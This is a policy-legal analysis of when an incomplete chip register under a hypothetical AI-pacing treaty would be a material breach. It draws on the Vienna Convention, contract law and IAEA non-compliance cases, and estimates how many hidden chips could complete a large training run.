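Under Article 60(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of ...".

A would repudiate the treaty if it had no right to withdraw but announced that it no longer considered itself bound. A state that keeps filing registers that omit some chips has not repudiated the treaty, so B would normally have to show that A violated an essential provision.

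The United States has never ratified the Convention, so Article 60 would not apply directly to a US treaty with China. That probably makes little difference. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court for disputes between states, treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Convention.

### Does the violation itself have to be serious?

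The wording of Article 60(3) concerns the importance of the provision broken, not the damage done. If the duty to file a complete register is essential, on a literal reading A commits a material breach by leaving out a single chip it had to list. Some governments expected problems with this article. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, objected in 1967 that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was "material", according to a collection of comments published by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law.

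Other lawyers think the violation must also be serious. The 1987 restatement of foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of US law, requires a "significant" violation of an essential provision.

The 1971 opinion gives them some support. South Africa governed the territory now called Namibia under a mandate from the League of Nations. After the League dissolved, South Africa refused UN supervision, and in 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate. The International Court of Justice upheld this decision as a response to "a deliberate and persistent violation of obligations" that destroyed the purpose of the relationship. One bad register would fall well short of that. However, the Court quoted the definition in Article 60(3) without adding a test of seriousness, and it did not need to decide whether a lesser violation would have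 been enough.

Under the literal reading, B could leave the treaty over a trivial violation whenever it wanted an excuse. The other reading prevents this, but A could then dispute whether the violation was serious enough. Since the law is unsettled, B would be wise to prove both that the provision was essential and that the violation was grave.

### Is a duty to report "essential"?

A could object that the treaty exists to limit dangerous training, and that the register is only paperwork. B's answer would go roughly like this:

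1. The purpose of the treaty is to keep both states from carrying out dangerous training runs.
2. Neither state will hold back for long unless it can tell that the other is holding back.
3. B cannot tell this without A's declarations.
4. A provision is essential if the treaty cannot achieve its purpose without it.
5. The duty to declare is therefore essential, and violating it is a material breach.

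Negotiators can secure the first premise by stating the treaty's purpose in the preamble. Making assurance one of the treaty's purposes could also shorten the argument. The second premise is a prediction about how states behave. A state might hold back on its own because it feared the technology, but then it would have had less reason to negotiate a treaty with inspectors.

The third premise is factual, and A would probably attack it first. B's satellites could find a site with 100,000 chips without the register, so A could argue that declaring the site was merely convenient. B could reply that satellites do not show what the chips are doing, and that inspectors need the register to draw their samples. The premise is stronger for small clusters and training runs, which B is unlikely to discover on its own.

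The fourth premise seems right, though A could say that "essential" should cover only the treaty's central promises. The Convention's drafters preferred the word "material" to "fundamental" partly to avoid that restriction. They wanted the rule to cover ancillary provisions that a party had considered essential to carrying out the treaty effectively, and a duty to report is a natural example.

It is less clear what counts as one provision. Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft requires several items in each register, including serial numbers where available. Omitting an available serial number violates an essential provision if the whole article is a single provision, but only a minor one if each item is separate. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by putting the duty to list every cluster in its own article.

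The best authority for B is again the Namibia opinion, in which the Court described the duty to submit to supervision and render reports as "an essential part of the Mandate". The comparison is a good one because the supervisors depended on South Africa's reports much as B depends on A's. But South Africa had rejected the duty entirely, and the General Assembly had also condemned its treatment of the inhabitants. The Court did not have to consider a state that filed its reports on time but omitted information from them. The opinion therefore supports the claim that a reporting duty can be essential, but not that every defective report is a material breach.

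That further claim is where the argument is weakest, and three cases show why.

Suppose first that A files its register a week late and nothing has changed since the last one. On the literal reading, B may already have a ground for ending the treaty. Few states would sign a treaty on those terms, and a tribunal would probably try to avoid that result. If A were late every quarter for two years, B could more plausibly call the violation persistent.

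Next, suppose an official types 1,200 for a site that holds 12,000 chips, but attaches a complete list of serial numbers. The entry is false, and Article 60 contains no exception for honest mistakes. But B could have counted the chips from the attached list, so it is hard to see how the error defeated the treaty's purpose. Without the list, the error would have hidden 10,800 chips as effectively as a lie. B's case would then depend more on how long the error lasted and what A did when it found out.

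Finally, suppose A deliberately keeps 5,000 H100s in a warehouse that appears on no register. On the assumptions used earlier, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Hiding them is probably a material breach on either reading. A might say that it used the chips only to forecast the weather, which could help it argue that the violation was not grave. But B could not have checked that claim before finding the warehouse.

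Legal argument alone cannot settle how many hidden chips are enough, because the answer depends on what the chips could do before B responded.

### Who may respond

If A and B are the only parties, Article 60 entitles B to invoke a material breach by A as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The treaty does not end automatically. B could, for example, suspend only its own reporting and leave the limits on training in place.

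When A breaches a treaty with many parties, the rules on how B can respond protect the parties outside the dispute. The parties other than A can terminate or suspend the treaty, either with A or among all the parties, but only by unanimous agreement. B acting alone can only suspend it. B can suspend the treaty between itself and A if the breach specially affects B. B can also suspend its own obligations towards everyone if a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" in the further performance of the treaty.

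Lawyers usually illustrate this last rule with disarmament treaties, because a state that arms in secret threatens all the states that have disarmed. A treaty on AI development would probably qualify for the same reason. In a coalition of forty states, one ally of A could therefore block termination but could not stop B from suspending its own obligations.

A might also try to block B by vetoing any finding that A had cheated. The American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft would presumably extend to such findings. In the Namibia case, the Court rejected a similar argument, that the League could have revoked South Africa's mandate only with South Africa's cooperation, because nobody can sensibly require the wrongdoer's consent. It also held that a right to terminate for breach exists even when a treaty does not mention one. A's veto would therefore probably stop the technical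 body from acting but leave B's own right to terminate intact, unless the treaty clearly excluded it.

### Notice, and the danger of acting too early

Before B can stop performing, Article 65 of the Convention requires it to notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, B may go ahead. If A objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The conciliators must report within 12 months of forming their commission, and their recommendations are not binding.

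The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention was based, attached procedural safeguards to every ground for ending a treaty because stable treaties matter so much to international security. But the three-month wait is poorly suited to a race to train a model, since about 1,300 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. B would plead special urgency, which the Convention does not define. It could also stop performing first and give notice of the breach when A complained, as Article 65(5) allows, but it would then bear the risk of being wrong.

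Hungary took a similar risk and lost. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project, a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped much of its work in 1989, citing danger to the environment. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river.

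In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had violated the treaty by diverting the water, but not by building the works that made the diversion possible. Hungary had therefore tried to terminate the treaty before any breach had occurred. It had also damaged its own right to terminate, because Czechoslovakia's wrongful act resulted from Hungary's earlier refusal to do its share of the work. The treaty remained in force even though both states had broken it.

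If B's satellites saw A fitting out a hall big enough for 50,000 chips, B could repeat Hungary's first mistake by treating this as a breach. Preparing a place to hide chips does not yet breach a duty to register them. Unless the treaty also required A to declare planned sites, B would have to wait until A had installed the chips and omitted them from a register that was due.

The ruling on Hungary's own conduct matters because A and B may both file incomplete first registers. If B barred A's inspectors and A withheld its register in response, B could hardly rely on the missing register to end the treaty. An unrelated gap in B's register should do less damage to B's case for ending the treaty, since it would not have caused A's violation.

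The Court did not set a fixed notice period for states outside the Convention. Both sides agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflected customary law. The Court, quoting one of its earlier opinions, added that the right length of notice depends on the case and that the parties should work it out in good faith. The United States and China might therefore be able to give less than three months' notice, though six days would be hard to defend without a real emergency.

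B could also lose the right to invoke the breach by waiting too long. Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty continues. B's intelligence agency might discover A's warehouse and want to watch it quietly for a year. If B's diplomats kept exchanging registers as usual during that year, A could argue that B had acquiesced. A confidential protest would probably protect B's position, but it would also reveal to A that B knew about the warehouse.

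### Countermeasures

B may have a lawful response even if A's omission is not a material breach. Under the law of state responsibility (the rules on the consequences of wrongful acts), an injured state may take a *countermeasure*, which means temporarily breaking one of its own obligations to make the other state comply. The obligation remains in force during a countermeasure, but A's earlier wrong excuses B for not performing it. Suspending the treaty under Article 60 would instead lift the obligation for as long as the suspension lasts.

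The Court set out the conditions for a lawful countermeasure in the Danube case. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act and target the state that committed it. The injured state must first have asked the wrongdoer to stop or make amends. The effects must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the rights involved. The measure must also be reversible, because its purpose is to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance.

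Czechoslovakia met the first two conditions but failed on proportionality, because it had taken 80 to 90 per cent of the water in a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share. The Court did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible.

If A hid 5,000 chips and ignored B's requests to register them, B could withhold the entries for a comparable part of its own stock. That looks proportionate, and B could quickly reverse it by filing the entries. Withholding a register of a million chips would be harder to justify, especially if A's hidden chips had not been used for anything dangerous.

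Responding with its own forbidden training run would be much riskier legally for B. B could delete the model afterwards, but its researchers would remember what they had learned. B would therefore be limited to a mild response, even though a secret run by A would be just as hard to undo. Suspending the limits on training under Article 60 would give B more freedom, but only if A's breach was material. Even then, Article 72 would require B to avoid acts that tended to obstruct the treaty's resumption, and A could argue that a very large training run was such an act.

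B needs no legal excuse for an unfriendly act that it never promised to avoid. For example, B can stop selling chips to A if the treaty does not guarantee A a supply.

### Writing a special rule

Article 60(4) preserves any provision in the treaty that applies in the event of a breach, so A and B can resolve these uncertainties when they draft it. They could provide that deliberately concealing a cluster above an agreed size is always a material breach, while a late or mistaken entry becomes one only if the party fails to correct it in time. They could also shorten the notice period to days and require the owner to switch off the disputed chips in the meantime.

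A special rule could protect A as well as B. It might rule out termination for minor errors, or require a neutral body to confirm the facts before B suspends anything. But B should not agree to wait for a body that A can veto.

### Contracts between companies

Contract law would govern a binding agreement between laboratories to pace their work, assuming that competition law allowed them to make one. American courts often consult section 241 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, to decide whether a failure to perform is material. It lists five circumstances to weigh. Applied to a laboratory that deliberately hid a large training run, they would probably come out as follows:

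| Circumstance in section 241 | The hidden training run |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | Most of it, if the other laboratory slowed down and gained no restraint in return |
| Whether compensation can make up for the loss | Only partly, because a lost lead is hard to price |
| How much the party in breach would forfeit | Little, unless it had spent heavily on performing the contract |
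| How likely it is to cure the failure | It can report the run but cannot undo it |
| Whether it acted in good faith and dealt fairly | It did not |

The Restatement gives no formula for combining these factors. Almost all of them point towards a material breach in this case, but almost all would point the other way if an honest laboratory filed a report a week late. American contract law therefore takes account of consequences and behaviour, which the wording of Article 60 leaves out. A material breach at first allows the injured laboratory to withhold its own performance. The laboratory can treat the contract as over only if the breach remains uncured for long enough.

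The laboratories could also copy the test for fundamental breach in the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, although the Convention would not govern a pacing agreement, which is not a sale of goods. Under Article 25, a breach is fundamental if it causes such detriment "as substantially to deprive" the other party of what it was entitled to expect under the contract. The breach is not fundamental if neither the party in breach nor a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen that result.

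Whether incomplete disclosure is a material breach would depend largely on what the injured laboratory was entitled to expect. A hidden cluster used for weather forecasting would deprive it of very little if it was entitled only to its rival's restraint, but might be a fundamental breach if it was also entitled to reliable information about that restraint. The contract should state that each party is entitled to both.

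English law also lets the parties make a term a *condition*, so that any breach of it, however small, allows the other side to end the contract. This resembles the literal reading of Article 60. In *Arcos v Ronaasen* (1933), the House of Lords allowed a buyer to reject wooden staves that were a fraction of an inch too thick, although they were fit for the barrels he planned to make. His real reason was probably that the price of timber had fallen. A laboratory that had just made a breakthrough could similarly use a rival's typing error as grounds for ending an agreement.

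The parties could instead have each laboratory *warrant* that its declarations are true and complete. A warranty in this sense is a promise that a fact is true, and the laboratory is normally liable if the fact is false, even if the mistake was honest. The usual remedy is compensation, but the contract can also allow termination.

Companies often soften such promises. A warranty that a register is complete "in all material respects" would excuse trivial errors but leave the parties to dispute what is material. A warranty that it is complete "to the best of the company's knowledge" would be worse, since the company could protect itself by not asking its subsidiaries what they owned. Requiring the company to make reasonable inquiries first would remove most of the incentive not to ask.

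Many contracts also contain a *cure period*, a fixed time in which a party may correct a failure before the other can end the contract. The sales convention similarly lets a buyer set a reasonable extra period if the seller misses a delivery date. If the seller still does not deliver, the buyer can end the contract without proving that the delay was fundamental. This would suit late registers well, because the injured party would avoid an argument about how serious the delay was, and an honest party would have a chance to catch up.

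A cure period should apply only to honest mistakes, not to concealment. If a laboratory could hide 5,000 chips until somebody found them and then register them within 30 days without penalty, it would have little reason to declare them earlier. Thirty days would also be long enough for those chips to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the party should have to stop using any undeclared chips while it corrects the register.

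### Why voluntary pledges fall outside these rules

Article 60 applies only to treaties. Article 2, as reproduced in *Vienna Convention of the law of treaties* (2018), defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called a memorandum or a joint statement can therefore be a treaty, but only if the states meant to create legal obligations.

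The White House Accord is not a treaty, because companies signed it, and it would be hard to enforce as a contract. American courts generally require a bargain in which each side gives something for the other's promise, and the Accord's four commitments all come from the companies. Someone who reasonably relied on one of these promises and suffered a loss might still have a claim, but that would be a different and harder case.

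The US–China incident channel involves states, but the two governments announced their plans in separate statements and used different names for their dialogue, which makes it difficult to find a text that both accepted as binding. The understanding on military AI has no published text. Unwritten agreements can bind states under customary law, but China would first have to prove what the United States had agreed to, which Bessent described in two different ways.

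If a signatory of the Accord hid a dangerous test result from its auditor, the other signatories therefore could not invoke a material breach. They could still leave, because the Accord does not legally bind them either.

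## How arms-control bodies have judged incomplete declarations

Five disputes over declarations that left out plutonium, uranium or missiles bear on A and B's problem. The IAEA's Board of Governors judged North Korea in 1993, South Korea in 2004 and Iran in 2025. The UN Security Council set a rule for Iraq about omissions in 2002. The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and decided the question itself, because the treaty had no outside judge.

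The three IAEA cases followed the same procedure. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. If inspectors suspect a violation, the Director General takes it to the 35-member Board. The Board can then make a *non-compliance finding*, a formal decision that the state has failed an obligation. This is not the same as finding a material breach. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, so members that do not want the Council involved have a reason to avoid the term "non-compliance".

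### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea filed its first declaration on 4 May 1992. It listed a small quantity of plutonium, which it claimed to have extracted from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors' samples did not fit North Korea's account. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the mixture of isotopes in the nuclear waste implied more plutonium than North Korea had declared, and that the declared plutonium implied more waste (IAEA, 1993). The analysis pointed to several extractions, not one, but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

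Inspectors then looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images, which a United Nations account says came from the United States, pointed to two sites. IAEA officials had already visited one and seen a one-storey building, but images taken during its construction showed another storey below. At the other site, somebody had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

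North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors take samples at two undeclared sites. It said that both were military sites and objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, a measure it had never before taken at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and four days later it accused IAEA officials of joining a plot against it.

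The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. According to the IAEA report, the violation was denying inspectors the information and access they had requested. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material to weapons. The Board did not need to know how much plutonium was missing to make either finding. The refusals were easy to prove because North Korea had put them in writing.

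The finding did not get inspectors into the two sites. In May the Security Council urged North Korea to honour its obligations but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### South Korea's experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in weapons-grade material. An investigation found that the undeclared work had begun much earlier. The quantities below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

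| Undeclared work | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide, barely enriched |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of product, averaging 10.2% uranium-235 and reaching 77% |

South Korea replied that the experiments had taken place without the government's knowledge or authorisation, and that scientific curiosity was the only reason for the plutonium work. It said that only the president of the national nuclear research institute had authorised the laser experiments. About 14 of the institute's scientists took part in them.

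South Korea's disclosure was less voluntary than it sounds. Inspectors had found two particles containing plutonium in samples from 1997, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when the IAEA asked about it in 1999. It did so only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the result. It also refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no sampling, and still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

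By August a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, had given inspectors wider access and required South Korea to declare more. Its declaration still omitted some of the uranium metal production, which became known only through the inspectors' work. South Korea had also falsely reported the dissolved plutonium fuel in 1983 as fuel that had never been in a reactor.

After the August disclosure, however, South Korea cooperated, letting inspectors interview scientists, take samples and seal the dismantled equipment. On 26 November 2004 the Board's chair issued an agreed conclusion that the failure to report was "of serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). The Board noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's corrections. It did not find non-compliance or report South Korea to the Security Council.

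The IAEA Board seems to have treated non-compliance as a question of how serious the failures were, even though the Director General had just listed four kinds of failure to report what the agreement required. That is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's own glossary, which sets no minimum for non-compliance.

### Iraq and Resolution 1441

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, the Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach, offered it a final opportunity to comply, and gave it 30 days to file an accurate, full and complete declaration.

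Paragraph 4 provided in advance that "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach. Read literally, the "and" requires both, so an incomplete declaration from a government that otherwise cooperated would not be enough. The paragraph also referred any such failure back to the Council for assessment, and the members disagreed over whether the Council then had to make a decision before a state could use force.

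Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December 2002 and maintained that it had no banned weapons left. Inspectors found gaps by comparing the declaration with older documents. Blix, who by then led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors in Iraq, reported on 27 January 2003 that some 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for, based on an Iraqi air force document. The declaration also omitted about 650 kg of imported material for growing bacteria, although Iraq had acknowledged the import in 1999.

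The American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had already called the omissions another material breach in December, but the Council never adopted that conclusion. Blix reported in March that Iraq was cooperating more actively, though its cooperation had not been immediate, as the resolution required. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March, arguing that the earlier resolutions authorized the invasion.

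The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's declaration did have gaps, but mostly in the records of weapons that no longer existed. B could similarly mistake missing records for evidence of hidden chips. A gap between supply records and A's register may mean that A is hiding chips, but A may also have scrapped some without keeping the paperwork.

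### Iran's undeclared sites

The IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear work from 2002 to 2015, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The IAEA closed the inquiry in December 2015, after Iran had reached a nuclear deal with the major powers. New questions arose in 2019. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations that year and the next and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the IAEA (2025).

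In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at the Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) explains that the uranium used at Lavisan-Shian came from about 10 kg of undeclared metal made in laboratory experiments. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

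Iran answered in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had declared everything. It blamed the uranium particles on sabotage and said the documents supplied by Israel were forged. It also argued that the Board had settled these questions in 2015. Like North Korea, Iran objected to evidence from an enemy, but the inspectors had collected the particles themselves.

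The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to DW. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), records the missing material in its preamble, but the non-compliance consists of Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time with the investigation. As in 1993, the Board did not need to establish how much material was missing.

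Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to express regret that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance after a year (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026).

The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) puts the vote at 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China claimed in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can each veto action by the Council. UN sanctions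 had already returned in 2025 through a separate process.

Iran now argues that the attacks have made safe inspections impossible. This is a serious answer to the complaints about access since June 2025, and the IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but they do not explain Iran's conduct in the six years before. The more recent dispute also differs because Iran had declared its stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, but the agency can no longer check where it is.

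Another of Iran's declarations is too vague to check. Before the June 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that, as of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. A could list a site this vaguely on its register, but B could not send an inspector there.

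### Russia's missile and the INF Treaty

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of these missiles and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, so each side then relied mainly on its own intelligence.

In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they helped Russia develop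 a banned weapon.

Russia first denied that the missile existed, then claimed that its maximum range was 480 kilometres. It displayed the missile and its launcher in January 2019. American officials stayed away, saying that nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

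On 4 December 2018 the American Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's other members supported the finding. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The 60 days were probably not a real chance to save the treaty. President Trump had already announced in October that he intended to leave, partly because China was building similar missiles and had never signed.

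### Did cooperation matter more than the amount?

| Case | Amount omitted | Evidence on intent | Self-correction | Cooperation when judged | Politics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Grams or kilograms of plutonium | Disguised waste sites | None | Refused inspections | American adversary | Non-compliance |
| South Korea | Under 1 g of plutonium, 200 mg of enriched uranium, 154 kg of uranium metal | Scientists' curiosity, according to South Korea | Partial, after years of denial | Active | American ally | "Serious concern" |
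| Iraq | Large gaps in records, few actual weapons | Disputed | Some late documents | Improving | American adversary | No Council finding on the declaration |
| Iran | About 10 kg of uranium metal, and unknown amounts elsewhere | Cleaned-up sites and false explanations, according to the IAEA | None | Poor | American adversary with Russian and Chinese support | Non-compliance |
| Russia | One type of missile | Split tests, according to the United States | None | Denials, then a display | Each side accused the other | Material breach, declared by the United States |

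The IAEA cases fit the claim that cooperation mattered more than the amount of undeclared material. The Board condemned North Korea without knowing what was missing, and Iran over roughly 10 kg of uranium metal and an unknown further amount. It did not condemn South Korea, which had failed to report about 154 kg of uranium metal and had also separated plutonium. The Board based both condemnations on how the state behaved once inspectors began asking questions.

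The small quantities may still have helped South Korea, because the Board cited them alongside the country's cooperation. Intent may have mattered too. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA assessed that Iran had used some of its uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, and had tested them with explosives. The agency reported nothing comparable in South Korea. Nobody can separate the effects of these factors with much confidence, because there are so few cases and the factors tend to occur together.

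South Korea's treatment also shows that the Board mainly considered recent cooperation. South Korea had denied its plutonium experiment and turned inspectors away, but it avoided a finding of non-compliance because it began cooperating about three months before the decision. This approach gives states a good reason to confess even after years of denial, but less reason to declare everything at the start.

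The rival explanation is that alliances decided the outcome. All four governments accused of a breach were American adversaries, and the one that avoided that accusation was an ally. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) makes this argument by comparing South Korea with Iran. South Korea used 3.5 kg of natural uranium in its unreported enrichment experiments, and Iran used 8 kg. The IAEA reported on both countries in the same week of November 2004, but then kept investigating Iran while South Korea went unpunished.

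The comparison is fair on quantities but leaves out the timing. The Board had not found Iran in non-compliance in November 2004 either. It did so in September 2005, a month after Iran resumed nuclear work it had promised to suspend. Until then, Iran had avoided a finding for nearly two years, partly by cooperating.

Some evidence also suggests that Washington did not simply protect its ally. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* cites diplomats who said the United States wanted the Security Council to take up South Korea's case, as a precedent for Iran. South Korea lobbied against this and won. Its friends on the Board may still have helped, but that result is hard to explain if Washington decides everything.

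Libya is a better test because it was an adversary that cooperated. It gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and invited inspectors in. In March 2004 the Board found it in non-compliance but praised its cooperation, and reported it to the Security Council only for information. Libya's cooperation spared it punishment by the Council, but not the finding of non-compliance. Cooperation may have spared South Korea that finding, though Libya had a far larger programme to confess.

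Cooperation seems to explain the Board's decisions reasonably well, but politics explains more of what happened next. Iraq was cooperating more in March 2003 than in December 2002, and the invasion still went ahead. Russia and China have voted against all three Iran resolutions since June 2025, regardless of the evidence. B can expect its allies and A's to divide in much the same way over an AI finding. A rule that depends on whether A refused an inspection, which both groups can see, will therefore probably hold up better in a dispute than one that depends on A's motives.

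### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A and B can treat each undeclared stock of AI chips as a violation, but they cannot infer as much from it as the IAEA could from North Korea's nuclear waste. Secretly separating plutonium is suspicious because plutonium has few innocent uses, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. If B found 5,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, A could plausibly answer that they belonged to a video company whose owner had never heard of the register. Honest omissions should also be far more common with chips, because many more people own chips than uranium.

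Software also leaves no isotopic trace. South Korea dissolved its fuel in 1982, and two particles were enough to raise suspicion 15 years later. Inspectors found uranium at Iranian sites even after workers had cleaned them up. A training run leaves logs, power bills and a model, and A could delete or falsify most of these. The model might fit on a few disks, and there would be no 200 cubic metres of waste to bury. Copies may survive, but they do not reliably show when or where the model was trained.

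Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. If A's hidden training leaves little physical evidence, B may also depend on A's own staff to reveal it. But although B can demand a sample, it has to wait for staff to choose to come forward.

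The greatest difference is speed. The IAEA could spend 11 months on North Korea's first declaration and about six years on Iran's undeclared sites because a state needs years to build an enrichment plant or a reactor. The 5,000 H100s in A's warehouse could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days, and a board might not meet twice in that time.

The amount of computation that matters would also change during the inquiry. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when a six-year inquiry opened would take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP when it closed. Sixteen H100s, which A does not have to register, could do that much computation in ten days.

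## How large an omission should trigger a response

The IAEA decides how much missing nuclear material should worry it by asking how much a state would need for one bomb and how quickly the state could build it. A and B can ask the same questions about undeclared chips and an unreported training run.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA's glossary (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material a state would lose in processing. The 2001 edition also gives a *timeliness goal* for each kind of material, which is the time within which inspectors should detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. The significant quantities are the same in both editions.

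| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The goals are shorter for material that needs less work to be made into a bomb. They are presumably also a compromise between speed and the cost of inspection, because a one-month goal is longer than the seven to ten days in which the IAEA thinks a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. The agency may allow itself more time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

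Inspectors use these figures to plan their work, not to decide whether a state has broken its agreement, and the glossary has no legal status. One significant quantity of natural uranium is about ten tonnes. South Korea's 154 kg of unreported metal was about 1.5% of that, and the roughly 10 kg that the IAEA identified in Iran was about 0.1%, yet the Board found only Iran in non-compliance. A significant quantity therefore measures how dangerous an omission could be, and a much smaller omission can still be a violation.

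### A significant quantity of chips

B needs to know how many undeclared chips could finish an unreported run before B could detect them and respond. The earlier formula for the length of a run, turned round, gives the number of chips needed to perform C FLOP in T days if each chip performs r FLOP a day:

N = C / (r × T)

An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. Over a 90-day reporting interval, each chip could perform about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If B needs one such interval, A could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time with about 1,300 chips, or 0.13% of its million chips.

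| Time B needs | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 390 chips | 3,900 chips | 39,000 chips |
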